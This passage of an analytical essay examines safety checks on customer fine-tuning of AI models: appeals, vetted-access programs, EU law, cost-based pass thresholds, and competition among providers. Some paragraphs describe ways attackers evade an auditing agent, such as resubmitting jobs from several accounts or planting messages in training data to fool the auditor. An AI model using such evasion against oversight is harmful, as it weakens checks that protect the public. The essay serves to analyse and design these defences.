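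A human reviewer could settle some disputes while revealing only the decision. At ten seconds an example, reading all 900 lines of a file would take two and a half hours and cost about $118 at $47 an hour. Reading only 17 flagged lines would take about three minutes and cost a little over $2. The reviewer would need access to the data. Microsoft keeps only its verdict, so a reviewer there would need a new copy of the data or a new run of the check.

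Human review would have helped the political-text researcher, whose purpose and public benchmark were easy to verify. Reviewers would be less reliable against a file like Qi and colleagues' obedience examples, which they might find harmless if hurried. A customer who wins an appeal against the data screen should therefore still go through the model check.

A provider could set a deadline for deciding appeals without revealing anything to attackers. The deadline would let a customer decide whether to wait or use another company's model. The provider would only have to make sure that a missed deadline didn't release the model automatically, since attackers could otherwise flood the reviewers with appeals and wait.

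OpenAI already uses warnings and deadlines in its checks on ordinary requests. According to OpenAI, an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets an error and a warning email, and usually has seven days to stop before it loses access to the model. Appeals are limited here too, because if OpenAI blocks one of the organization's users, it currently has no way to unblock that person's identifier.

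### Vetted access

Vetted access gives customers looser limits once they have proved their identity and purpose. OpenAI offers it for the life sciences and Anthropic for cybersecurity. Both programs' application procedures are much clearer than anything available to rejected fine-tuning customers, but neither company mentions fine-tuned models when describing its program.

One of OpenAI's several programs, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is for organizations that want to use its mainline models for biology. Applicants have to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe research that fits their institution's mission. They also have to confirm that they have rules on misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person who oversees access. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and compensate OpenAI if their violations of the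 terms lead to claims by others. The form doesn't include a timeline for decisions.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and they must request an application from their account representative. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on subjects with both beneficial and dangerous uses, but not on weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects.

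A separate program covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model. OpenAI's *Request access* requires similar controls and a government ID check, again without a deadline. Approved institutions can use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers need separate approval to build it into their own software, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

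Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company updated in October 2026, has three levels:

| Level | Intended users | Main evidence | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams and individual researchers | Proof of identity, a description of the work and, for organizations, basic security controls | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Firms and in-house teams that test systems by attacking them | Stricter controls and proof of expertise, such as an accreditation or certified staff | Two weeks, currently longer |
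| Specialized Access | Testers of critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test the systems and a list of tasks that the second level doesn't allow | None |

Applicants can see their status online and reapply seven days after a rejection, ideally with stronger evidence. Those who apply for an upper level but qualify for a lower one get the lower level of access while they wait. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work even after approval, and a security firm needs separate approval to use the program for its clients.

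Anthropic's verification program probably doesn't help customers who want to tune Claude. Tessl, a software company, reported after OpenAI's May announcement that businesses could still tune Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. But the program is hardest to get on Bedrock, where Anthropic currently offers it only to organizations exempt from its data retention rules.

Some customers could use vetted access instead of fine-tuning. If the bank from the previous section has an experienced testing team, it might qualify for Red Team Access and use Claude to attack its own chatbot. Neither company's program offers anything to a therapy company or a content moderator, and Microsoft's approval to change content filters didn't help Ayala's organization.

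Vetting also burdens honest applicants. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude to find security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude found one, but Anthropic's safeguards stopped it from helping with the fix. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, submitting an ID and losing control over data, and fixed the problem with GLM 5.3, an open model. Some of these objections are too strong. Anthropic's target for the lowest level is two days, and organizations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal work. But two days is a long time to wait for permission to repair a known flaw, especially when an open model requires no application.

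### Does the law require reasons or an appeal?

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an explanation. Under its Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a hosting service that restricts a user's information because it is illegal or violates the service's terms must provide "a clear and specific statement of reasons." According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, the statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule and why it applies, any use of automation, and the user's options for redress. OpenAI's training-file notice would fall well short of these requirements.

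It is unclear whether Article 17 applies to fine-tuning. The act's definitions, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, describe hosting as storing information provided by a user at that user's request. A fine-tuning provider does this when it stores a customer's training file. EDAA's *DSA Obligations for Hosting Services*, an industry guide, also counts cloud computing platforms as hosting services.

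But Article 17 covers only certain restrictions, such as removing content, making it less visible or suspending a service. Refusing to train on a file isn't necessarily any of these, though a customer could argue that it suspends part of the service. That argument is weaker after a failed model check, because the provider is withholding a model that it produced rather than information that the customer supplied.

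Even if the customer won that argument, the law would guarantee reasons but not an internal appeal. The act requires a complaint system only from online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread information to the public at a user's request. A company that tunes a private model for one customer doesn't spread information to the public in this way.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, which will give OpenAI stricter duties under the act, including risk assessments and independent audits. These duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that they apply to ChatGPT's search function. They don't give fine-tuning customers a right to an explanation.

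Two other European laws are even less likely to help. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A safety check on a customer's model doesn't obviously belong in that category. The Platform-to-Business Regulation requires a platform to give reasons when it suspends or terminates a business user's account, according to BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth*. But it applies to platforms through which businesses reach consumers, and a rejected tuning job normally leaves the account open. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* also describes a proposal that would repeal the regulation.

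## How strict should the pass threshold be?

Customers can rarely get a rejection reversed, so it matters a lot how strict the provider makes the check. With a given test, a stricter pass threshold blocks more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Only a better test can both let fewer dangerous models through and block fewer harmless ones.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured this trade-off in Jev, a filter for ordinary prompts. Stricter settings let fewer harmful prompts through but refused more legitimate ones. The size of the effect depended on the prompts. Across a wide range of settings, few of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a common test set, got an answer. The harmful prompts in XSTest are harder to recognize, and looser settings let many more of them through. A provider that tests its threshold only on easily recognized attacks could wrongly conclude that strictness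 hardly matters.

The best figures for tuned models come from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The auditing agent's detection rate rose from 6.2 to 56.2 percent when the researchers accepted a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Accepting a rate of 5 percent raised detection only to 60.1 percent.

### How many blocks are right?

The share of blocked models that are malicious depends on the base rate, which is the share of all tuning jobs that are malicious or dangerous. No provider appears to publish its base rate, so the numbers of malicious jobs here are illustrative.

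Suppose that 50 of 10,000 jobs are malicious. A check that detects 56.2 percent of them catches about 28. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other 9,950, it blocks about 100 honest jobs. Only 28 of the 128 blocks, or 22 percent, are right. If only five jobs are malicious, the check catches about three and still blocks about 100 honest ones, so under 3 percent of its blocks are right. In general, the share is:

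b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. With 50 malicious jobs, the agent's three settings give these results:

| False-alarm rate | Malicious jobs caught | Honest jobs blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 28 | 100 | 22% |
| 5% | 30 | 498 | 6% |

The alarms look much more reliable in the study itself, because eight of its 13 models were malicious. At the 1 percent setting, about 90 of the agent's 91 alarms were right. Test sets with a high share of positive cases are common. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined 11 evaluations of software meant to detect hijacked AI agents, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. They calculated that if only 2 percent of sessions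 were attacks, one of their own detectors would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one, even though it ranked an attack above a harmless session about 88 percent of the time.

The number of false alarms also depends on what honest customers do. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent. A provider with many security or mental health customers should therefore expect more false alarms than one whose customers mostly sort support tickets.

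EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This is only a loose guide to the base rate of malicious tuning jobs, which could be far lower, because the estimate covers every kind of violation and measures revenue instead of jobs. If 5 percent of tuning jobs were malicious, 75 percent of the blocks in the example would be correct.

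### A rule for when to block

A low share of correct blocks doesn't prove that a check is too strict, because a wrongful release may do much more damage than a wrongful rejection. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss from a wrongful rejection, and H the harm from a wrongful release. Releasing the model costs p × H on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × L. Blocking is cheaper when:

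p × H > (1 − p) × L

Solving for p gives the rule:

p > L / (L + H)

This applies the principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that an automatic classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. Doctors use a similar rule, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Pauker and Kassirer. For example, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but wants to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

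Suppose a wrongful rejection costs $5,000 in wasted work and lost business, and a wrongful release does $1 million of harm. The cut-off is then 5,000 / 1,005,000, or about a 0.5 percent chance that the model is harmful. The provider should therefore block even a model that is 99 percent likely to be harmless.

Given these costs, even the check whose blocks are correct less than 3 percent of the time is worth running, because it prevents about $2.8 million of harm and costs honest customers and the provider about $500,000.

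But the provider should tighten the check only if the extra blocks prevent more harm than they cost, even when the check as a whole saves money. In the example with 50 malicious jobs, moving from a 1 percent to a 5 percent false-alarm rate catches about two more malicious jobs and blocks 398 more honest ones. The extra blocks prevent $1.95 million of harm and cost $1.99 million, so the provider should stay at 1 percent. With only five malicious jobs, moving to 5 percent would cost about ten times as much as it saved.

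### From a probability to a pass threshold

The rule gives a probability that a model is dangerous, while a pass threshold is a share of failed test answers. To convert one into the other, the provider needs to know how often harmless and dangerous models each give failing answers.

Suppose that in the earlier invented category of 200 questions, harmless models give bad answers 2.5 percent of the time, dangerous ones do so 10 percent of the time, and 50 in 10,000 models are dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each additional bad answer multiplies the odds of danger by about 4.3. A model with ten bad answers has a 0.13 percent chance of being dangerous, and a model with 11 has a 0.56 percent chance. The cut-off of 0.5 percent lies between them, so the provider should set the pass threshold at 5 percent and block any model with 11 or more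 bad answers.

The calculation makes the test look better than it is, because real models don't come in only two kinds, and a model with a backdoor may give no more bad answers than a harmless one. It is still useful for seeing what happens when a provider gets the costs wrong.

### Two ways to get the costs wrong

A provider may count only its own losses from a wrongful rejection and leave out the customer's lost weeks and canceled product. Microsoft's own losses, for example, would include the training fee, which it doesn't charge when a model fails its check. If a provider counted only a refund of $120, the average price of a job in the auditing-agent study, the cut-off would fall to 0.012 percent.

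A provider may also count only part of the harm from a wrongful release. Most victims of a scam-writing model have no connection to the company that served it. If the provider bore only $10,000 of the $1 million, through bad publicity or legal costs, it would block only models more than about 33 percent likely to be dangerous.

The table applies both errors to the 200-question example. The last column uses the full costs of $5,000 and $1 million for 10,000 jobs:

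| What the provider counts | Cut-off | Blocks at | Harmless models blocked | Dangerous models released | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses and harm | 0.5% | 11 bad answers | 1.3% | 0.8% | $1.0 million |
| Only the $120 refund as a loss | 0.012% | 9 bad answers | 6.6% | 0.1% | $3.3 million |
| Only $10,000 of the harm | 33% | 15 bad answers | 0.02% | 9.3% | $4.7 million |

Both errors more than triple the cost, although they move the pass threshold by only a few answers. An outsider who knew the threshold would find it hard to tell whether a provider was being careful, careless or selfish.

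A provider that makes both errors may end up close to the right cut-off. If it counts only a $120 refund and $10,000 of harm, its cut-off is 1.2 percent, and it blocks at 12 bad answers instead of 11. That is partly luck, because the errors roughly cancel only when the provider ignores similar proportions of both costs.

### Where the rule is weakest

The harm from a wrongful release is the hardest number to estimate, and rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that a dangerous model does $1 million of harm and a 1 percent chance that it does $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, and the cut-off falls to 0.045 percent, nearly all because of a guess about a rare event.

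At that cut-off, the rule would block every model in the example with 50 malicious jobs. Even models that pass the agent's check at the 1 percent setting have a 0.22 percent chance of being malicious, because the check misses 22 of the 50 malicious jobs. The provider would have to find a much better test or stop offering fine-tuning.

Anthropic came close to this position with biology, though its checks applied to ordinary requests rather than fine-tuned models. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic," according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It expected many false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model.

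Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August 2026, the company reported about 85 percent fewer biology-related switches after rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it. A strict threshold can therefore be reasonable while a provider improves its test. It was also less disruptive here than it would be at a release gate, because blocked users still got an answer from another model.

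The rule also assumes that the harm is the same however suspicious a model looks. *The threshold model revisited* separately considers medical cases in which probabilities and outcomes depend on each other. They probably do in fine-tuning too, because a skilled attacker is better at hiding an attack and may also do more damage with the model. Some of the worst models may therefore have low risk scores.

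Attackers can also adapt to the check. The auditing agent's developers tried to distract it and failed, but they warn that a sophisticated attacker might succeed, for example by planting messages in the training data to convince the agent that the dataset is harmless. A simpler method is to submit the same job repeatedly. If an attacker submits it from three accounts and each audit has an independent 56.2 percent chance of catching it, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 82 percent. The 5 percent setting, with its 60.1 percent detection rate, lowers that only to 78 percent and blocks five times as many honest jobs. Limiting repeated attempts would probably help more than tightening the threshold.

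The probabilities are also guesses, and a risk score can look like a probability without being one. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes this point about software that labels an essay "98% AI-generated." In its example, about 16 or 95 percent of the essays flagged by the same detector are AI-written, depending on how common such essays are. In the auditing-agent study, the 1 percent setting flagged models that scored at least 9 out of 10. If 50 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, a model with such a score would have a 22 percent chance of being malicious, not 90 percent.

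A provider would normally correct its estimates by comparing them with later outcomes. But *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a calibration paradox for AI agents that must decide whether to act, in which the available outcomes are only a noisy substitute for what the threshold is supposed to measure. The problem is worse at a release gate, because nobody finds out what a blocked model would have done and wrongful releases rarely come to light. Complaints come mostly from honest customers, so a provider that adjusted its threshold in response to them would tend to make it too loose.

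A provider can get better evidence by submitting its own test jobs, both harmless and malicious, without telling the people who run the gate. It could also publish the result of its calculation under several assumptions. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned documents, leaves the ratio between the two costs to whoever governs the system and tries ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20, whereas the example here uses 200.

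### One threshold or several?

Microsoft holds every customer to the same standard. OpenAI sets a separate threshold for each category but doesn't describe any variation by customer. A single standard for all customers is easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but it can't be right for everyone, because L, H and the base rate differ between customers.

The case for varying the threshold by type of harm is strong because some harms are harder to reverse than others. If a hosted model insults people, the provider can withdraw it and most of the harm stops, but withdrawing a model doesn't take back weapon-making instructions that someone already has. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* similarly recommends judging risk by whether an action can be reversed.

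Suppose that a wrongful release costs $20,000 in the insults category and $100 million in the weapons category, with everything else as before. The cut-offs are then 20 percent and 0.005 percent, and the provider should block a model at 14 bad answers about insults but at eight about weapons. The weapons threshold would also block 13 percent of harmless models. The provider therefore has good reason to ask many more questions about weapons, so that it can better distinguish harmful models from harmless ones.

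Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company already varies its safeguards for ordinary requests by model and policy category, in line with the model's capability. As of September 2026, the company counts biology, but not cybersecurity, among the categories with few false alarms.

Error rates can also vary widely within a category. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one set of filters wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26.05 percent of those in an expert-level one. A uniform threshold could therefore wrongly flag a far larger share of questions from professional chemists than from students. Larger filters generally made fewer of these errors without becoming easier to bypass, so the provider could reduce them by paying for a better check.

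Varying the threshold by customer makes sense if the provider has good evidence about who the customer is. Suppose only 1 in 10,000 models from vetted customers is dangerous, instead of 50 in 10,000. With the original costs, the provider should block these customers' models at 14 bad answers instead of 11. This would reduce the share of harmless models blocked from 1.3 to 0.06 percent. A similar rule for the data screen might have helped Ayala's organization.

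Loosening the threshold for trusted customers carries two risks. Attackers would try to buy or steal these customers' accounts, which would raise the rate of malicious fine-tuning in the group with the loosest checks. Vetting customers also doesn't prevent fine-tuning from accidentally making a model less safe. The safest approach would loosen the threshold only for the categories that a customer's work requires. A malware analyst, for example, might get a looser threshold for illicit acts but the ordinary one for self-harm.

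### A second test for borderline cases

A provider can release the models that look safe, block those that look dangerous, and examine the rest more closely, instead of deciding every case with one test. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* assigns a penalty to closer examination so that examining every model closely isn't automatically the best policy.

A review that costs A and is always right is worthwhile when p is between A / H and 1 − A / L. At $118, the earlier estimate for a person to read 900 training examples, that range is 0.012 to 97.6 percent, which includes almost every job in the example. But real reviewers make mistakes, and a provider doesn't have enough of them to examine every job.

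A second test is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if two tests err independently, their combined false-alarm rate is the product of their individual rates. Two tests with rates of 1 and 5 percent would together block only 0.05 percent of harmless models. If both tests use the same model with different prompts, they tend to fail on the same cases, and the second may add almost nothing.

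The detection rates multiply too, so a second test can cost more than it saves. Suppose the provider retests the 128 blocked jobs from the base-rate example with a test that catches 80 percent of malicious models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The test clears about 95 harmless jobs and about six malicious ones. At the original costs, releasing the harmless models saves about $470,000, but releasing the malicious ones does $5.6 million of harm. The savings would exceed the harm only if the second test missed fewer than 1.7 percent of the malicious models.

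A provider can reduce this problem by making the first test broad and basing the decision on a second, more accurate test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for ordinary conversations. In one version, a filter that needed little compute examined everything and passed about 10 percent on to a more accurate one. A later two-stage version flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the company's previous system, and resisted human attackers better. OpenAI does something similar when it suspects a user of breaking its rules, and may hold back an answer while it runs more checks.

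A release gate has more time for a second test than a chat service does, since customers already wait for training to finish. But a strict check can look lenient if its false-alarm rate leaves out the cases it refers for review. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a system with a false-alarm rate of 11.70 or 1.51 percent, depending on how the researchers counted referrals. The system sent 68.5 percent of all traffic to a reviewer. At that rate, 10,000 tuning jobs would produce 6,850 reviews, which would take about 1,700 hours at 15 minutes each.

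## Does competition push providers to keep the checks light?

A provider that knows the right pass threshold may still set a looser one if it expects strictness to drive customers away. The argument that competition has this effect runs as follows:

1. Customers notice rejections and delays.
2. They see little benefit from the check.
3. They can switch to a provider with a lighter check.
4. A strict provider therefore loses business, so providers keep their checks light.

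Customers certainly notice rejections, but the other premises hold for only some customers. No public evidence shows that a provider has loosened its check to keep business.

### Do customers notice, and do they see a benefit?

Customers notice a rejection because it leaves them with no usable model. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer called OpenAI's safety blocks "awful" and complained that a dataset they had spent time and money on was blocked a month later. Another pointed to many other threads about the same error. But customers usually learn how strict a provider is only after they have prepared their data, since no provider appears to publish its rejection rate. Strictness can therefore drive away people who have experienced or read about a rejection, but not those who are only comparing price lists.

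Delay is a weaker complaint, since a working check is short compared with the wait for a tuning job. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns in *Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning* that a job can take several hours, so few customers would notice a ten-minute check.

Most of the benefit of a check goes to people other than the provider and the customer, such as those a scam-writing model would have cheated. An honest customer gains nothing when the provider blocks someone else's scam model, but can gain from a check on their own model, because harmless training data can weaken its refusals. Companies seem to think that customers care about this. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), which announced tuning for one of the company's smaller models, listed safety among the benefits and claimed that the company's tuning technique preserved the original model's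 low risk of harmful outputs.

But customers can't see this benefit, because OpenAI's brief notices contain no scores and no comparison with the untuned model. If providers gave every customer a safety report, more customers might consider the check part of what they were paying for.

### What the providers describe

Switching providers helps a rejected customer only if the new provider checks less or checks for different things. Seven providers describe quite different arrangements. In the table, "closed" means the maker keeps the model's weights private, and "open" means anyone can download them.

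| Provider | Models customers can tune | What the provider describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own closed models, until January 2027 | Checks on the training file and on every tuned model |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's models | Checks on the training file and the tuned model, with thresholds that customers can't change |
| Amazon | Claude and others | Automated tests that can flag a Claude tuning job |
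| Google | Gemini | An optional quality test, and adjustable filters on Gemini's answers |
| Thinking Machines | Open models, including its own | A right to monitor, but no obligation |
| Together AI | Open models | A right to monitor |
| Fireworks | Open models | Content rules that it can enforce |

A provider may check fine-tuning jobs even if its guide to submitting them doesn't mention it. Amazon's guide covers the steps from choosing a model to starting the job, and mentions no safety check. But AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* explains an error message that customers see when automated tests flag their job as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's license terms.

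The same mistake is possible with Google. Google Cloud's overview of Gemini tuning mentions no safety check. Its *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an evaluation that customers can add to a tuning job, but the examples measure qualities such as fluency. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that block harmful answers from Gemini's text models, with thresholds that customers can adjust. In DiSorbo and colleagues' experiment, Google accepted every dataset, including those that OpenAI rejected. That could mean that Google screens data more lightly than OpenAI, or that it screens for different things.

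Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells a tuning service called Tinker, makes the least commitment to monitoring customers. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give it "the right (but not the obligation)" to review customers' content and use of the service, by machine or by hand. Together AI, which rents out computing for open models, similarly tells customers that it may monitor their use. *Acceptable Use Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, covers the content rules of Fireworks, another host of open models. ConductAtlas counts such clauses on 286 of 352 platforms, so their presence at Fireworks is weak evidence of how Fireworks behaves.

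A provider that reserves the right to monitor may check thoroughly, occasionally or not at all. The wording may also reflect legal caution, since a company that promised to monitor everything could be held to that promise.

The clearest descriptions of safety checks come from companies that tune closed models, while companies that tune open models mostly reserve rights. Competition could explain this difference, but so could the availability of the models. Anyone can download the same open model and tune it themselves, so a release gate on it stops only attackers who lack the equipment or skill to do so. A gate on a closed model such as GPT-4.1 protects a model that attackers can't get any other way.

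Tinker's design also makes the models trained on it harder to check. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer's code controls the training and can get answers from the model at any time. The service therefore has no obvious point at which training ends and the model check should begin, a problem that a company with no competitors would also have.

### How open models let a rejected customer leave

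A customer rejected by every hosted service could still fine-tune an open model. They could reuse the same training file, though they may have to change its format. They could download a model, train it on their own or rented machines, and run the result without needing a provider to see the data or approve the model. A few professional graphics cards can be enough for the training, as they were for Bowen and colleagues.

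Customers who don't want to manage the machines themselves can pay another company to do the training and still keep the model. Thinking Machines lets customers download the weights of certain open models, including their own changes. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises "custom models you own." Once customers have the weights, they can run the model anywhere, and the company that trained it can no longer monitor it or shut it off. OpenAI's customers never receive their weights, so they have to start again if they leave.

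Customers have many open models to choose from. Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker in October 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, the largest with a trillion weights. The company has also cut its prices, and it reports that some customers have trained models that beat the leading general models at the customers' tasks. This is a seller's claim about its successes, but it is plausible for narrow tasks, where fine-tuning helps most.

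Switching providers is harder for the customers who most often need to. Thinking Machines Lab's standard terms forbid customers to upload health information, and Together AI bans medical information "of any nature." A therapy company whose file of real patient conversations was rejected elsewhere therefore can't move it to either service, unless it negotiates a separate contract with Thinking Machines that overrides the ban. Otherwise, it would have to remove the patient data or replace it with invented data, find another service, or run everything itself.

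Security companies also have to read the terms carefully. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the weights the company publishes, prohibits using them to create malicious code. It makes users responsible for their own compliance, and the company can do little to inspect copies on other people's computers. An honest customer who follows the terms may therefore have fewer options than an attacker who ignores them.

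### When would lost customers change the check?

Even if some rejected customers leave, the provider has reason to loosen the check only if their departure costs it more than the check saves. Ignoring computing costs, a provider gains from running a check when:

m × h > w × q × v

Here m is the number of malicious jobs the check catches, h is the harm the provider itself would bear from each wrongful release, w is the number of honest jobs the check blocks, q is the share of customers with blocked honest jobs who leave, and v is the profit each departing customer would have brought.

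In the earlier example with 50 malicious jobs in 10,000, a check with a 1 percent false-alarm rate caught 28 malicious jobs and blocked about 100 honest ones. Suppose the provider would bear $10,000 of the harm from each malicious model it released and loses $5,000 in profit with each customer who leaves. The check then saves the provider $280,000. It costs $500,000 if every rejected customer leaves, so the provider breaks even when 56 percent leave. If only five of the jobs were malicious, it would break even at less than 6 percent.

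Easier switching raises q and can make a profitable check unprofitable. Competition is dangerous mainly because the provider bears so little of the harm. If it had to pay the full $1 million per release, it would keep the check even if every rejected customer left.

### Why did OpenAI withdraw?

OpenAI has one of the most fully described release gates, and it is leaving the market for self-serve fine-tuning. That makes it tempting to conclude that strict checks drove it out. OpenAI gives these dates:

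| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never tuned a model can't start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
| January 6, 2027 | Nobody can start new jobs |

Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models they came from. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions from its developer service on January 14, 2027. If so, a model tuned on the last possible day would work for about a week. The date needs confirmation, because OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and its list of retirements still didn't include these in late July, less than six months before the reported date.

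OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The year before, OpenAI had spoken more favorably of fine-tuning in its advice to businesses, comparing an ordinary model to a suit from a shop and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

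Customers have suggested other reasons. One in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* thought that OpenAI might be saving money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected a shortage of computing power and did not expect fine-tuning to return until OpenAI's new Stargate data centers had spare capacity. Neither offered evidence, though the long queues for tuning jobs in 2025 and 2026 are consistent with a shortage.

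Sawers also quotes two people in the industry whose accounts are compatible with OpenAI's. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, argues that a few specialized companies are training models more than ever, while everyone else has turned to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant, writes that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives, for both sellers and users.

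OpenAI was closing other developer products at the same time. On June 3, it announced the end of its Evals platform for testing models, its Agent Builder and its reusable prompts. None of these served tuned models to customers, so the cost of a release gate can't explain their closure. A general effort to simplify the product range could explain both these closures and that of fine-tuning.

Nobody quoted here blames the closure on the cost of safety checks or the loss of customers to more lenient rivals. Abdullin's word "risky" comes closest, but he doesn't specify the risk. The order in which customers lost access doesn't establish the motive either. A company worried about misuse might shut out unknown organizations first, but so might one that wanted to wind down a service without stranding its paying customers. The cost of computing is unlikely to be the motive by itself, since the check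 in the earlier worked example costs about a sixth as much as an average $120 job. The best-supported explanation is the one OpenAI gave, though companies choose which of their reasons to publish.

The withdrawal could still make checks lighter across the market. Customers who want to stay with the same models can turn to Microsoft, which demonstrates tuning GPT-4.1 to summarize medical research (Microsoft, 2026) and has its own release gate. Others may move to open models. If many do, a smaller share of all tuned models will undergo a strict check, even though no provider has changed its threshold.

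### Pressures in the other direction

Liability gives providers a reason to check, but they can also use contracts to shift some of it to customers. Thinking Machines Lab requires customers to cover claims that arise from their fine-tuning. Its contract caps most liability on each side at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater, but doesn't cap this duty. The duty protects the provider only if the customer can pay, and a scammer using a stolen credit card won't. Victims never agreed to the contract, so they may still be able to sue the provider. Together AI reserves the right to suspend a customer to prevent a credible risk of harm or liability, but by then the customer may already have the weights.

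Reputation probably matters most to companies with famous models. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic has warned that enforcing its rules against misuse may slow its revenue growth, so at least one large company openly accepts some loss of business. A small company that hosts open models has less reputation to protect, and the public may blame the model's maker instead.

The owner of a closed model can also stop resellers from competing by offering lighter checks. Under the terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, customers who use Claude through Amazon must follow Anthropic's usage policy, and Amazon runs automated tests for tuning data that conflicts with Anthropic's terms. If Anthropic demanded the same of every reseller, a rejected customer would gain little by switching to another. The maker of an open model can write similar rules but can hardly enforce them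 once someone has downloaded the model.

Buyers in regulated industries seem to ask for data protection rather than strict checks on the tuned model. Thinking Machines Lab writes that customers in security-sensitive industries set a high standard, which it met with single sign-on, access controls, audit logs, encryption and private network connections. These features protect the customer's data, but none of them tests whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests. Privacy can also make checking harder. Together AI customers can choose to have their data deleted as soon as the company has processed it, which would leave little for a later safety review.

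Governments have so far put mostly indirect pressure on providers to check fine-tuned models. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't prescribe a test for each customer's fine-tuned model. Companies with closed models also have a political reason to keep their checks. Stanford HAI argues in a policy brief that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. A company that wants lawmakers to regard its closed models as safer than open ones has to show that customers can't easily remove the safeguards.

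### What models of safety races predict

The best-known model of similar pressures among companies that develop AI comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

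A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can narrowly overtake it by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. It therefore prefers to overtake when e × s is greater than Δ, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety at or below Δ / e.

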